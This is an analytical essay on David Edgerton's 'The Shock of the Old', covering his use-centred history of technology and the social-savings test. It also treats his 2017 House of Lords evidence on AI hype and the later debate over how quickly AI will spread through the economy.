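# David Edgerton's "The Shock of the Old" and forecasts of rapid change from AI

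## The argument of The Shock of the Old

David Edgerton, born in Montevideo in 1959, is a British historian of science, technology and industry at King's College London. He was the first head of Imperial College London's centre for the history of science, technology and medicine and led its move to King's in 2013.

Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old: Technology and Global History since 1900* (2006) criticizes the custom of writing the history of technology as a series of inventions. It covers the machines, materials and techniques of the twentieth century, from corrugated iron to the contraceptive pill. Edgerton had already made the case to other historians in *From innovation to use* (1999), an article arguing that English-language scholars had confused the study of innovation with the study of technology. More recently, he and others have applied the argument to forecasts about AI. A new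 edition of the book, *The Shock Of The Old* (2019), came out in April 2019. The publisher describes it in the same words as the 2011 ebook, as a challenge to the belief in an era of ever-increasing change, and doesn't advertise a new thesis.

### Invention, innovation and use

In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) distinguishes three terms that people often conflate when they talk about technology. Invention is the creation of a new idea, innovation is its first use (a much narrower meaning than in business), and diffusion is the spread that follows. People then use and repair the technology for decades, and perhaps give it up. In *De la innovación al uso*, Edgerton (2002) remarks that English has special terms for novelty and for growing use, but none for plain use or for decline. He calls a history that follows techniques in use, whatever their age, "use-centred", and the usual kind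 "innovation-centric".

Histories of technology usually produce timelines of innovation: flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945, the contraceptive pill in 1955, the internet in 1965. Edgerton objects that readers take these for the dates when the techniques changed the world, though techniques are typically used most decades later. Steam power is associated with the industrial revolution around 1800, but it was used more in 1900, in both absolute and relative terms. Electrification had its largest effect on American industrial productivity in the 1920s, so dating that effect from the innovation in the 1880s would put it about forty years too early.

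The timelines also have a selection problem. Edgerton said in an interview, Oxford University Press's *A Few Questions for David Edgerton*, that historians tend to pick the innovations that were most in the public eye at the time. As a result, histories repeat old publicity. In 1948, one writer counted three industrial revolutions already past or under way and announced that atomic energy and supersonic flight in the stratosphere would bring a "fourth Industrial Revolution".

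Edgerton's opening example shows how a story about novelty can leave out older technology. In March 2004 an unmanned NASA aircraft, the X-43A, flew for ten seconds at about Mach 7, and a newspaper presented the flight as the latest step in a century of steady advance. But pilots in X-15 rocket planes had reached Mach 6.7 in a programme that ran from 1959 to 1968. The B-52 bomber that carried the X-43A into the air dated from the 1950s and had also carried X-15s. The engine was a variant of the ramjet, which had powered a British anti-aircraft missile designed in the 1950s.

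### Persistence, maintenance and imitation

Old techniques persist, and some grow. Britain burned more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s, and the world burned more in 2000 than in 1950. Since the late 1960s, factories have made many more bicycles than cars each year. Horse power on American farms peaked around 1915, but a photograph in the book shows a farmer in Washington State using twenty mules to pull a combine harvester in 1941, about twenty-five years after tractors began to replace animals in parts of the country. Other techniques decline and then recover. The Pill reduced American condom sales in the 1960s, but after AIDS appeared, world production capacity rose from 4.9 billion condoms a year in 1981 to 12 billion in the mid-1990s.

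Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Population and income rose through the century, so the total for coal or cement could rise even while its role in the economy shrank. The claim about steam is stronger because it concerns steam's relative importance.

Much of technical people's work is maintenance, or keeping existing things running. Edgerton writes that most scientists and engineers have operated and looked after things rather than designed new ones. Even at Bayer, a German dye firm that set up a research laboratory in 1891, only 20 per cent of the chemists worked in research in the early years of the twentieth century (Edgerton, 2008, ch. 8). Firms can also learn from maintenance. MacIver (2020), in *From Maintaining to Making*, quotes Edgerton on enterprises that began by maintaining a technology, went on to manufacture parts or the whole of it, and eventually innovated. Edgerton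 adds that others never got past maintenance.

The book's account of malaria in India shows most clearly what happens when maintenance lapses. In 1951 the country had 75 million cases and 800,000 deaths. Spraying with the insecticide DDT began in 1953, and by 1961 cases had fallen to 50,000. DDT was attractive because it killed mosquitoes cheaply and needed little of the patient drainage and surveillance of earlier campaigns. But nobody dealt properly with new outbreaks, and by the late 1970s cases had climbed back to perhaps 50 million. Health authorities returned to older drugs and netting.

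Edgerton cites an estimate that the purchase price of a personal computer is only 10 per cent of its lifetime cost, with the rest going on installation, repairs, upgrades and training. Berg (2007), reviewing the book for the Australian magazine *Policy*, objects that Edgerton gives no source for the figure and that such studies usually concern office machines. The figure is best taken as a rough indication for businesses.

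The third claim is that most countries advance by taking up techniques that others used first, because innovation happens in a few countries and firms while use happens nearly everywhere. The Argentine city of Salta, for example, had more than 200 cars by 1915, though it had played no part in inventing the car. Edgerton calls techniques "creole" when they leave their place of origin and find a larger use somewhere else. He also concludes that a country's own innovation does not determine its success, since the most innovative nations of the twentieth century were not the fastest growing.

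That conclusion applies to single countries but not to the world as a whole. A country behind the leaders can grow quickly by copying because the leaders have already done the innovating. Fast growth among imitators therefore does not show how much innovation contributes to global growth.

### The horse and the V-2

Edgerton writes in the introduction, "The horse made a greater contribution to Nazi conquest than the V2." The V-2, a ballistic missile that Germany first fired in combat in 1944, is prominent in popular memory of the war, along with tanks and jets.

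The German army relied mostly on horses for transport in the Second World War. The website Lone Sentry says the army had an average of about 1.1 million horses during the war, and that only 52 of its 322 divisions were armoured or motorised in November 1943. Perry, in an article for the Warfare History Network, writes that horses pulled two-thirds of the army's vehicles and supplied 80 per cent of its motive power, and that as many as 750,000 horses and mules took part in the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union. Both sources are popular military histories, and the share of "motive power" depends a good deal on how one counts it, but their accounts are consistent. The Allies also used animals. The historian Steven Shapin, in a *New Yorker* review circulated as *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, mentions that a single American division took more than ten thousand horses and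 mules through the Italian campaign, and that General Patton wished he had many more.

The number of horses shows that the German army used them, but how much they mattered depends on what could have replaced them. The obvious substitute was the lorry, and Perry attributes the reliance on horses to Germany's failure to motorise. Without horses, then, most divisions would have had to leave their guns behind. An army with enough lorries would presumably have used them instead, but neither this nor the army's dependence on horses strengthens the case for the V-2's importance.

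The Shock of the Old gives fuller figures for the V-2 rocket, which carried about one ton of explosive some 200 miles and could be used only once. British intelligence worked this out during the war, but the estimate met disbelief because an aeroplane could carry ten times the load farther, and do so repeatedly. Germany nevertheless made nearly 6,000 V-2s. Development and production cost around $500 million, about a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb. All the V-2s together had less destructive power than one large British or American air raid on a city. Edgerton reports an estimate that Germany could have built 24,000 fighter aircraft instead, about four for every rocket.

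At least 10,000 slave labourers died producing the V-2, and the rockets killed around 5,000 people. That is about 1.7 deaths from making each V-2 and 0.8 from its use, which Edgerton rounds, "very crudely", to two and one. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) similarly reports that the prisoners who died fitting out the factory and making the rocket outnumbered the Allied civilians and soldiers it killed by more than two to one.

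### The test of significance

The comparison with fighters and bombers is an informal version of a test that Edgerton takes from economic historians. The test measures a technique's significance by the difference between its cost or benefit and that of the best available alternative, not by how many people use it. Paper clips are everywhere, but people could staple, pin, punch or bind their papers instead. They use clips because clips are slightly better for many purposes, so a technique can become ubiquitous with only a small advantage over the alternatives.

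Edgerton finds that much writing about technology tacitly assumes there were no alternatives. He cites a press article that described a world without computers, in which almost nothing worked, and concluded that computers were extraordinarily important. But the article had really described every computer breaking down on the same morning. If electronic computers had never existed, people would have gone on using and improving punched-card machines, analogue devices and teams of human calculators. Edgerton grants that many uses of computers may have no alternative, and an honest assessment of their importance has to isolate those uses.

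Economic historians put a number on significance with an estimate called the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of the method, defines it as the extra cost that society would bear if it had to get the same things done with the innovation taken away:

social saving = (unit cost of the alternative − unit cost of the new technique) × quantity

To calculate the social saving from a new technique, the historian estimates what each unit of the work it did in a given year would have cost using the best alternative, subtracts the actual unit cost, and multiplies the difference by the number of units. If a million people get something for $8 that would otherwise have cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Historians can then compare techniques by dividing each saving by national income. In practice they use prices instead of costs, because records of costs rarely survive.

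Robert Fogel, the American economic historian who devised the measure in the early 1960s, applied it to the railways of the United States in 1890. Other scholars had called the railway decisive for American growth. Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same points by canal and wagon. His upper estimate was 4.7 per cent of national output in 1890. An economy growing at, say, 4 per cent a year makes that up in about fourteen months, which fits Edgerton's statement that without railways Americans would have had to wait until 1891 or 1892 for the output of 1890. Leunig records a limitation that Edgerton's summary omits. The 4.7 per cent covers only freight, not passengers, and relies on a rather crude extrapolation from farm goods to other freight.

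The estimated benefit of a technology depends almost entirely on the alternative it is compared with. Fogel calculated that, for the same railways carrying the same tonnage of farm produce between regions, the saving was more than a third of national income if wagons were the only alternative, and about 1 per cent if canals were also available. Because the alternative mattered so much, he planned 37 canals that had never been dug, totalling 5,000 miles, and checked the gradients on detailed maps to see whether they would have been profitable.

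The amount of traffic a railway line carried was a poor guide to its value. In a parallel study of American railways, Albert Fishlow found that the main trunk lines carried a large proportion of the traffic but accounted for only 8 per cent of the total social saving, because they ran where good canals already existed. The more valuable lines replaced wagons on bad roads.

The test can also show a loss. Britain built a series of advanced gas-cooled nuclear reactors from the 1960s, and all were still generating electricity when Edgerton wrote. The forecast loss, compared with building pressurised water reactors, a rival design, was about £2 billion in 1975 prices.

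The formula overstates the benefit whenever a lower price creates new demand. Suppose that at $10 only 800,000 of the million customers would have bought. Those 800,000 gain $2 each, or $1.6 million. The other 200,000 buy only because the price fell. They value the purchase at between $8 and $10, so they gain about $1 each on average, or $200,000. The true benefit is $1.8 million, but the formula gives $2 million because it applies the full $2 gain to the new customers too.

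The error is negligible when the price falls slightly, but it can exceed the true gain when the price falls a lot. Leunig works through the case in which total spending stays constant as the price changes (an elasticity of minus one). The true gain is then 95 per cent of the social saving when the price drops by a tenth, 69 per cent when it halves, and only 26 per cent when it falls to a tenth of its old level. For passenger railways in England and Wales in 1865, where fares had dropped to about an eighth of the cost of a stagecoach and demand responded strongly, the social saving is four and a half times the true gain.

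This bias suited Fogel's purpose. He wanted to show that the railways were not indispensable, and if an estimate that errs high is still small, the true gain from cheaper transport is even smaller. The formula is less useful to someone who wants to prove that a technique was hugely important, because a large estimate may overstate the gain.

### Objections from reviewers

Reviews of the book were mostly favorable. American Scientist (2007) called it pathbreaking, and Oxford University Press Canada quotes the *Journal of American History* as calling its rebuttal of the standard story "completely convincing". The criticisms are more useful for judging how widely the argument applies.

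Berg denies that Edgerton's argument is new. He writes that historians had long distinguished invention from innovation, and that diffusion was already the central issue in the major works of the field. Edgerton never claimed to be first. His 2002 article quotes several predecessors, including the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who had complained that historians wrote as if diffusion did not exist, and the Swedish historian Svante Lindqvist, whose critique Edgerton calls the sharpest he knows. Edgerton's point was that most histories had carried on as before. Berg has a case about originality, but it does not affect whether Edgerton's argument is true. Weber (2024) continues the work in *Beyond Innovation and Use, or Why We Must Follow Technologies through Time*, which wants historians to go further, into maintenance and repair.

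The choice of examples is harder to defend. Berg found "a thematic collection of trivia", and American Scientist thought that Edgerton had picked some cases for their vividness rather than for what they added to his central themes. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, in Strange Horizons, liked the book but thought that Edgerton challenged conventional analysis much more often than he offered his own. Breadth is partly the point of a global history, and Edgerton does assess the V-2 and the British reactors properly. But both were government-funded prestige projects, like the supersonic airliner Concorde, which he also considers a dreadful waste of money. He notices this and warns against concluding that markets choose better, offering mass car ownership as a possible counterexample, though without figures. He also acknowledges that nobody has assessed motorisation, electrification or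 civil aviation in as much detail as Fogel assessed railways. Edgerton therefore proposes a test but applies it mainly to techniques that were likely to fail it. He spends many pages on the persistence of coal and bicycles, which is evidence that they were used, but by his own rule use is not enough to establish significance.

American Scientist also criticises the book for not covering patents, incentives and markets, which decide which ideas spread. The complaint about patents is slightly overstated, since the chapter on invention discusses who held them and how little licence income universities earned from theirs. But the chapter treats patents as evidence of who invents and barely discusses what they encourage. In the Oxford University Press interview, Edgerton said that he did not want use-centred history to replace the history of invention, and that scholars need both and should stop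 confusing them. This answers in principle the charge that he neglects invention, but it does not address the lack of discussion of incentives.

The argument has most difficulty with real discontinuities, where a technique changes what an economy does as well as what it costs. American Scientist raises a version of this problem when it asks whether broad economic trends can reliably identify ideas that may prove transformative. Critics of Fogel had made a similar objection to the social saving. The economist Paul David argued that cheap transport let other industries grow to an efficient size, and that the benefits might reach ten times Fogel's figure. He named no such industries, but Leunig gives a plausible example in the retailer Sears, whose 786-page catalogue of 1897 depended on quick, reliable delivery that canals could not offer. Leunig accepts that the social saving captures little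 of the change in an economy's structure, such as the movement from farming to industry. An attempt to measure one such effect, the gain from firms clustering together, found that it was small for Britain in 1911, again because canals had already provided much of the gain.

Edgerton's best reply is in his treatment of the V-2. He concedes that a technique can be inefficient at first and efficient later, which economists call the distinction between static and dynamic efficiency. The long-range rocket made little sense when it carried a ton of ordinary explosive. Once it could carry a hydrogen bomb, it caused so much more destruction per dollar that it did make "a certain sort of sense", at least to the governments that built it. He also makes an exception for electricity, conceding that a world without it is harder to imagine than one without cars or aeroplanes. The test can therefore detect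 a discontinuity if the historian repeats it later, using the alternatives available then. It is much less useful for forecasting, since an accountant who showed in 1945 that the V-2 was a waste of German resources would have learned very little about missiles in 1965.

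## What Edgerton has said about AI

Edgerton set out his view of AI most fully on 19 December 2017, in evidence to a House of Lords select committee studying the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The session covered the stories people tell about the technology. He appeared with Peter McOwan, a roboticist at Queen Mary University of London, and David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society. Edgerton claimed no expertise in AI, according to the official transcript, the House of Lords' *Professor David Edgerton, Professor Peter McOwan and Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2017). He suggested that the others might be better informed, and when a member asked what Britain's strengths in AI were, he replied that he could not say.

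### The precedents of 1948 and 1963

The chairman asked which accounts of AI were dominant and whether they were accurate. Edgerton replied that many presented AI as the main novelty in a "fourth industrial revolution", a term he thought the World Economic Forum had popularised two or three years earlier. The term was much older. Harry Elmer Barnes, an American historical sociologist, promised a fourth industrial revolution from atomic energy and supersonic flight in 1948. In the 1960s he decided instead that the fourth had begun in 1935 and that a fifth was under way. Edgerton added that many fourth industrial revolutions were going on around 1960.

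This is good evidence against the label, which writers have attached to whatever was new at the time. It is weak evidence about AI, since writers can apply a bad label to an important technique as easily as to a minor one.

The second precedent is closer to AI. Edgerton read out part of a speech that Harold Wilson, then leader of the Labour Party, gave in 1963. Wilson said that computers already had powers of memory and judgment far beyond those of any person or group. He added that in America change was coming faster to white-collar professions than to engineering, because costings and wage sheets were easier to program. He also said that machine tools could now produce machine tools without human help, and that people would have to assert control over machines or lose it.

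Edgerton used Wilson's speech to show how unoriginal the current arguments were, and it does that well. However, some of Wilson's claims were more accurate than others. Machine tools did not start to reproduce themselves in the 1960s, but computers did take over wage sheets and costings from clerks. Someone who dismissed the whole speech as hype would have missed a fairly good forecast.

The chairman asked whether the answer was to keep telling people that all this had happened before. Edgerton agreed, and said people should assume that most such rhetoric is "just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago" unless there is evidence to the contrary. He had told the *Financial Times* much the same that April, in an interview excerpted in King's College London's *Big Tech Vs Big Brother* (2017).

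Computer Weekly's online report of the session, *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee*, says Edgerton called the hype "ahistorical, crude nonsense". That harsher phrase is not in the transcript, where he used "crude" and "ahistorical" in one answer and "nonsense" in another.

### Rejection, elites and the cost of hype

Viscount Ridley, a science writer, asked why the public welcomes some technologies, such as mobile phones, and resists others, such as shale gas. Spiegelhalter answered that people warm to a technology when they feel a personal benefit from it. He said surveys in the 1970s showed that people found microwave ovens as frightening as nuclear power stations, until they had the ovens at home.

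Edgerton rejected the assumption that resistance to new techniques needs a special explanation. People invent many more techniques than they can use, so they must reject most of them, and scientists do much of the rejecting themselves. The public therefore has "a perfect right, indeed a duty" to reject most of what is on offer. When Baroness Bakewell, a broadcaster, asked whether marketing might lead people to the wrong choice, he said that consumers were only some of the people who choose techniques. He thought that competition between firms, together with governments' research programmes, almost certainly did not produce the best technical development. In his view, a society should ask what it wants and then how to get it, which might involve either a freer market or a more active state.

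The point about numbers is sound, but it applies to techniques that have just been invented, when a newly patented device will probably fail. As Spiegelhalter pointed out, by 2017 people were already using machine learning whenever they followed a phone's directions or let a camera find a face. AI had therefore passed the stage at which most inventions fail.

The witnesses also disagreed about who was responsible for bad information. McOwan complained of sensational negative stories in the newspapers, and Spiegelhalter wanted AI researchers to work with journalists on better ones. Edgerton thought it far too easy to blame the media. He blamed "elite understanding", saying that supposed experts discussed AI and other novelties in an "extremely crude, ahistorical, unanalytical evidence-free" way. He also saw a danger in treating one technique as the driver of social change, because specialists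 in that technique then become the authorities on society.

At the end of the session, Baroness Grender asked each witness for one recommendation. The first answer was that "the public are not the problem" and that elite understanding of technical change is. The transcript attributes this answer to Spiegelhalter, but it is probably Edgerton's, because it repeats Edgerton's earlier argument almost exactly. Spiegelhalter also gave a different recommendation, on data literacy, which he said he had made before, and the transcript records no recommendation under Edgerton's name.

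Ridley pressed Edgerton for an example of a country preparing its children for a future that never came, and asked whether Britain had trained too many nuclear engineers in the 1960s or had missed the integrated circuit. Edgerton said that Britain had arguably trained too many scientists and engineers, since so many went to work in finance. He also said that it had invested far too much in atomic energy and supersonic transport, and would have been better off without Concorde or the advanced gas-cooled reactor. "It is not a cost-free exercise to hype one technique over another," he told the committee.

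The reactors support Edgerton's argument, since his book reports that they lost about £2 billion. His argument about finance is weaker, because banks may simply have paid mathematicians more than industry did. He also left half of Ridley's question unanswered. A country can lose by neglecting an important technique as well as by overspending on a poor one. Ridley gave the integrated circuit as an example of neglect, but Concorde and the reactors can only illustrate overspending.

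### Driverless vehicles

The sociologist Lord Giddens, who called *The Shock of the Old* "a terrific book", challenged the sceptics on the panel most directly. He said that only a few years earlier people had thought an autonomous vehicle completely impossible. Such a vehicle has to cope with situations that are new to it, so it must in some sense learn, and he thought something significant was going on.

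McOwan answered, and Edgerton did not join in. McOwan accepted that most people would class driverless cars as AI, but he preferred to call them reactive and autonomous. He described Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines in which a light sensor drives a motor. Depending on the wiring, the machine moves towards a light or away from it, so an observer may think it likes or fears light. Engineers can combine many such simple reactions into complicated behaviour. He added that driverless cars have accidents partly because they meet patterns that were missing from their training data. Giddens replied that even a car without general intelligence would have to be "amazingly complex" before anyone trusted it on the road.

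Later, when Bakewell said that automatic cars would put all taxi and lorry drivers out of work, Edgerton replied, "If we have them." He said he could see many arguments against automated cars and many for buses, trains, walking and cycling. He added that assuming everyone would travel in driverless cars would mislead the public about the future.

This reply addressed whether driverless cars are desirable, but Bakewell had asked what would happen to drivers if the cars came. It also did not address Giddens's point about what machines had become able to do. But Edgerton did not predict that driverless cars would fail, so their arrival does not refute him. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, which bears out Giddens's point. Bakewell's forecast has not come true, since people still drive the great majority of the world's taxis and lorries. A month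 earlier, the legal technologist Richard Susskind had told the same inquiry that self-driving cars would have a fundamental effect on 10 to 15 per cent of the community, in five, ten or fifteen years. Nine years later, they have not had an effect on that scale.

### Which claims can be checked

The first of two forecasts Edgerton made to Bakewell was that each new technique "will have a small effect in relation to the total economy". This is very likely true of most techniques, because there are so many, but as a rule about every technique it conflicts with his own book, which makes an exception for electricity. He also didn't say how small an effect he meant, or what counts as one technique. People use the term "artificial intelligence" for many things, including speech recognition, translation and driving. If these count as separate techniques, each could have a small effect even if their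 combined effect was large.

AI systems in 2026 are far more capable than anything the witnesses discussed, and far more people use them. But statistics do not yet clearly show a large effect on the output or employment of a whole economy.

Edgerton also said that Brexit would probably affect the jobs open to Britain's children much more than AI would. He was almost certainly right about the first few years, since Britain left the European Union in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, has assumed that leaving will make British productivity 4 per cent lower in the long run than if Britain had stayed. That estimate doesn't measure the effect on jobs, and there is no equally settled figure for AI. Edgerton's forecast also concerned whole careers, and a child who was ten in 2017 is only nineteen in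 2026. Brexit was largely a single change in the terms of trade and migration, whereas AI is still improving, so AI may eventually affect those children's jobs more than Brexit does.

Edgerton's other main claim was political. He told Grender that Parliament had no duty to make people "embrace changes that are dictated from above", and that it should give them choices to judge collectively. He thought Britain had partly managed this after 1945 and could do so again, though he said people had had good reasons for stopping. He also warned that talk of ethics could be a way to avoid talking about economics and politics.

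That view is compatible with AI being important, and no figure for jobs or output could refute it. If AI does transform the economy, the public has more reason to want a say in how. A harder problem is whether one country can make such a choice while its competitors make a different one. Edgerton partly addressed this when Lord Swinfen asked about an AI arms race. He accepted that countries were competing to some extent, but said Britain might be able to use AI without inventing it, as his book argues most countries have done with most techniques. That makes winning the race less urgent, but his answer doesn't address what a country would lose by refusing AI altogether.

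### The presumption against novelty

The rule about "reheated nonsense" is a claim about where the burden of proof lies, and its value depends on what past false alarms can show. Ridley had argued for it in November, in his exchange with Susskind. He said that people had issued dire warnings about automation since the threshing machine, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1949 and a US presidential commission in the 1960s, yet employment had grown throughout. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) studies two earlier periods of perceived AI hype, from 1960 to 1975 and from 1980 to 1990. Spiegelhalter had worked in the field during the second, and remembered the claims for its "expert systems" as "utter puff".

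A record like this shows that enthusiasm is poor evidence. If people announce a revolution whether or not one is coming, their announcement is almost no evidence for or against it. A listener should start from how often new techniques prove transformative and then look for better evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that people had proclaimed twenty revolutions and one was real. The next would start with a 5 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19. If researchers then found evidence that was ten times as likely if the technique was transformative as if it was ordinary, the odds would rise to 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the chance to 84 per cent. So even a strong presumption should give way fairly quickly to good evidence.

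The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and the real one is hard to find. A list of false alarms leaves out the cases where enthusiasts were right, as some were about electricity. It is also unclear when an alarm can be called false. Edgerton's book stresses that techniques often have their largest effects decades after their first use, so a warning about computers in 1963 may have been early rather than wrong.

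Edgerton did not tell the committee what evidence would change his mind. His book suggests one kind, a large measured advantage over the best alternative. Another would be a series of dated forecasts that came true. A witness from the call-centre business, an industry of just under a million workers, gave the inquiry a dated forecast. The witness expected the number of people needed to deal with customers to fall by about 40 per cent by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. No such fall had happened by 2020, and the second forecast seems to have been badly wrong too.

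Susskind's argument suggests a third kind of evidence. He agreed with Ridley that new jobs would appear, but thought that machines would eventually do those too, and he had found no sign that people would keep an advantage in them in the very long run. Earlier workers could move from physical tasks to mental ones. If he is right, machines should begin to take over new occupations soon after they appear, which would be strong evidence that the old pattern had broken. A machine's ability to do something new, like the driving that impressed Giddens, is weaker evidence, because people may have good reasons not to use a technique much even when it works. Still, such demonstrations have become far more common since 2017, which weakens the presumption.

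### What the committee made of the evidence

The House of Lords committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. In it, the committee quoted Edgerton on the duty to give people choices, and included his extract from Wilson in a short history of fears about "technological unemployment" since the 1920s. The committee also noted AI's cycles of boom and bust, and advised caution because the excitement at the time was unlikely to last indefinitely. It concluded that many hopes and fears about AI did not match reality.

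The committee was less inclined to agree with Edgerton about jobs. It reviewed estimates such as that of the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who put 47 per cent of American employment at risk of automation, and it recorded Susskind's opinion that many predictions of job losses were "entirely unreliable". It accepted that such forecasts were speculative, but it called the future "unknown territory", the opposite of Edgerton's message that everyone had heard this before. It expected AI to disrupt a wide range of blue- and white-collar jobs over the coming decades.

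The committee also differed from Edgerton on trust. He had said that the aim should be knowledge and understanding, and that "an abstract thing like AI" was not something to trust. The committee's report said that the government must build public trust and confidence in how to use AI. Although Edgerton had warned against stories that Britain had special strengths waiting to be exploited, the committee saw a "unique opportunity" for Britain as a pioneer of ethical AI. It was closer to his position when it dismissed vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI as unrealistic.

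### Later statements

Edgerton has been hard on critics of technology too. In *Human Says No*, he reviews *The Machine Age*, the historian Robert Skidelsky's warning about machines and the hype around them. He agrees that the boosters need criticism, but complains that Skidelsky wrote about books and hardly at all about machines, and that most of the books were not about machines either. In a podcast, *The Shock of the Old, a conversation with David Edgerton*, he said that humans already control the future and that the question is which humans. He added that the promise of a technological revolution can be a way to put off other kinds of change.

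He discussed AI at greater length in 2026, in an interview with Bell on the podcast *Generative Futures*. Bell listed comparisons that prominent people had made. Sundar Pichai of Google had compared AI to fire and electricity, the AI researcher Yann LeCun to the printing press, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Edgerton called these comparisons public relations aimed at investors and governments. He said the speakers had looked for something big, and he asked why they chose fire over the wheel, or the Manhattan Project over the project to build the B-29 bomber. He said AI had not yet had a major impact and was "very largely hype", so the right comparison was with earlier hype. His example was nuclear power, whose promoters had promised electricity too cheap to meter.

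Edgerton's view had hardly changed in nine years, though AI had changed a great deal, perhaps because he was always asking about effects on society, which appear more slowly than new abilities. But some of what he told Bell fits poorly with his own principles. He thought the Manhattan Project an odd comparison partly because nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945. In his book, however, he judges a technique by the difference it makes, not by how often people use it, and nuclear weapons have shaped the plans of every major power without being fired. He also said that predictions are likely to be wrong and that no new technique has an exact parallel in the past. Both points count against the executives' comparisons, and equally against using nuclear power to predict that AI will disappoint. He advised a serious investor to study the technology as it is now and guess what will happen.

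## How critics of AI forecasts use the book

### Promoters and futurologists

The plainest use of the book against AI forecasts is in *The hype around AI is a trillion-dollar lie* (Kaul, 2026), an essay for the Indian news site Newslaundry. Kaul takes from Edgerton the points that promoters of new technologies too often set the agenda for discussing technology, and that use of a technique typically peaks decades after its invention. He adds that promoters are optimistic because they gain most if people believe them. He compares them to fund managers, who stay cheerful in every market because they earn money as long as clients keep investing.

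Both points are in the book, but neither shows how fast AI will spread. Kaul's own example of the railways illustrates the difficulty. In the 1840s British promoters planned six lines between Leeds and Manchester when one or two would have done, and many investors lost their money. Yet the railway, Kaul writes, went on to change the world. So promoters with an obvious interest can be wrong about the profits and right about the technique. (Edgerton, who follows Fogel in doubting that American growth depended on railways, might not accept even that much.)

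The point about decades depends on the starting date. Kaul dates AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, for which the computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term. That was seventy years ago, so maximum use could be near. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it could be a long way off, though a technique can have large effects before its use peaks.

Kaul draws the rest of his case from other writers. He cites the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's figures that American farms had seventeen million horses and only 246,139 tractors in 1921. He also cites Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Kaul admits that nobody has defined the short run or the long run, which makes the law very hard to refute. He concludes that AI may well transform work and productivity, but more slowly than its promoters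 promise. This conclusion is milder than his title and Edgerton's own verdict that AI is mostly hype.

In *shock therapy for the hype hustle* (2026), Paul Graham Raven, who works on futures himself, has a wider target, futurology that starts from technology. He calls the book savagely "anti-hype" but not anti-technology. He quotes Edgerton's argument that a history of past futurology will undermine most present claims to novelty, and recommends the book to other futurists so that they can recognise recycled forecasts. This is a fair reading, though a recycled forecast can still come partly true, as Harold Wilson's forecast about clerks did.

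Raven concedes that Edgerton refutes one history without proposing another, which some of his colleagues consider a serious flaw. He considers it an advantage because it leaves room for other people to tell better stories, less focused on invention and on the rich West. That seems right for historians, but it helps forecasters less, because they need to know how long techniques of a given kind usually take to spread and how often they matter. The book has many striking cases but doesn't give these typical times or frequencies.

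Critics who apply the book to AI are also extending its argument to a kind of technology that it covers only briefly. Bruce Sterling remarked in Strange Horizons that computer enthusiasts were still too new for the book's criticism to apply fully to them, and that the futurist who fares worst in it is H. G. Wells.

### Historians and scholars of maintenance

Lee Vinsel and Andrew Russell do not appear to have cited *The Shock of the Old* against forecasts about AI, though their work might lead readers to expect it. Their book *The Innovation Delusion* argues that an obsession with the new has disrupted more important work. They also founded the Maintainers, a research network, according to Places Journal's *Lee Vinsel*. In an interview for the Californian radio station KPFA, Vinsel discussed how talk of innovation has obscured maintenance and care. He has also warned, in connection with generative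 AI, that technology bubbles are a poor source of information.

Maintenance does bear on forecasts of rapid change from AI. A firm that installs an AI system has to check it, update it and eventually replace it, and a forecast that leaves out this work will overstate the gain. It is less clear how much this work slows change, because someone who expects rapid change can accept that most technical work is maintenance and reply that AI will do much of the maintenance too.

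Historians of technology have taken little part in at least one related debate, about what AI will do to the writing of history. Dunlavy (2024) looked at discussions of this question in *A View from the Periphery, Thoughts on AI, and a Glance Backward*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only one of the seven contributors to a forum in the *American Historical Review* was a historian, and the same person was the only historian among the four speakers on a Royal Historical Society panel. The journalist Dan Gardner complains more broadly, in *The History of Technology is Most Relevant*, that history is almost absent from public conversation about AI.

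### AI as normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the most developed argument that AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people staying in control of it.

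Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages, which Narayanan also set out in slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers develop a method, such as a large language model. Companies build products on it. Individuals adopt the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organisations adapt their working practices and business models, and governments may have to change the law. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives the example of a language model that becomes a legal research tool, which somebody must then persuade large numbers of law firms to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor call the second stage "innovation", a word Edgerton keeps for a technique's first use.

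Each stage can move only so fast, and the later stages can slow the earlier ones. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the reasoning at the start of a debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A system that drives cars or books travel has to learn from its failures in real conditions. Its developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and customers may not want to use the system while it still fails.

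On this account, the last steps limit the overall pace because better models do not remove the obstacles there. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also argue that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most work. The remaining parts are slow for other reasons, often regulation, so using AI to speed up the easy parts again gains little. They distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what.

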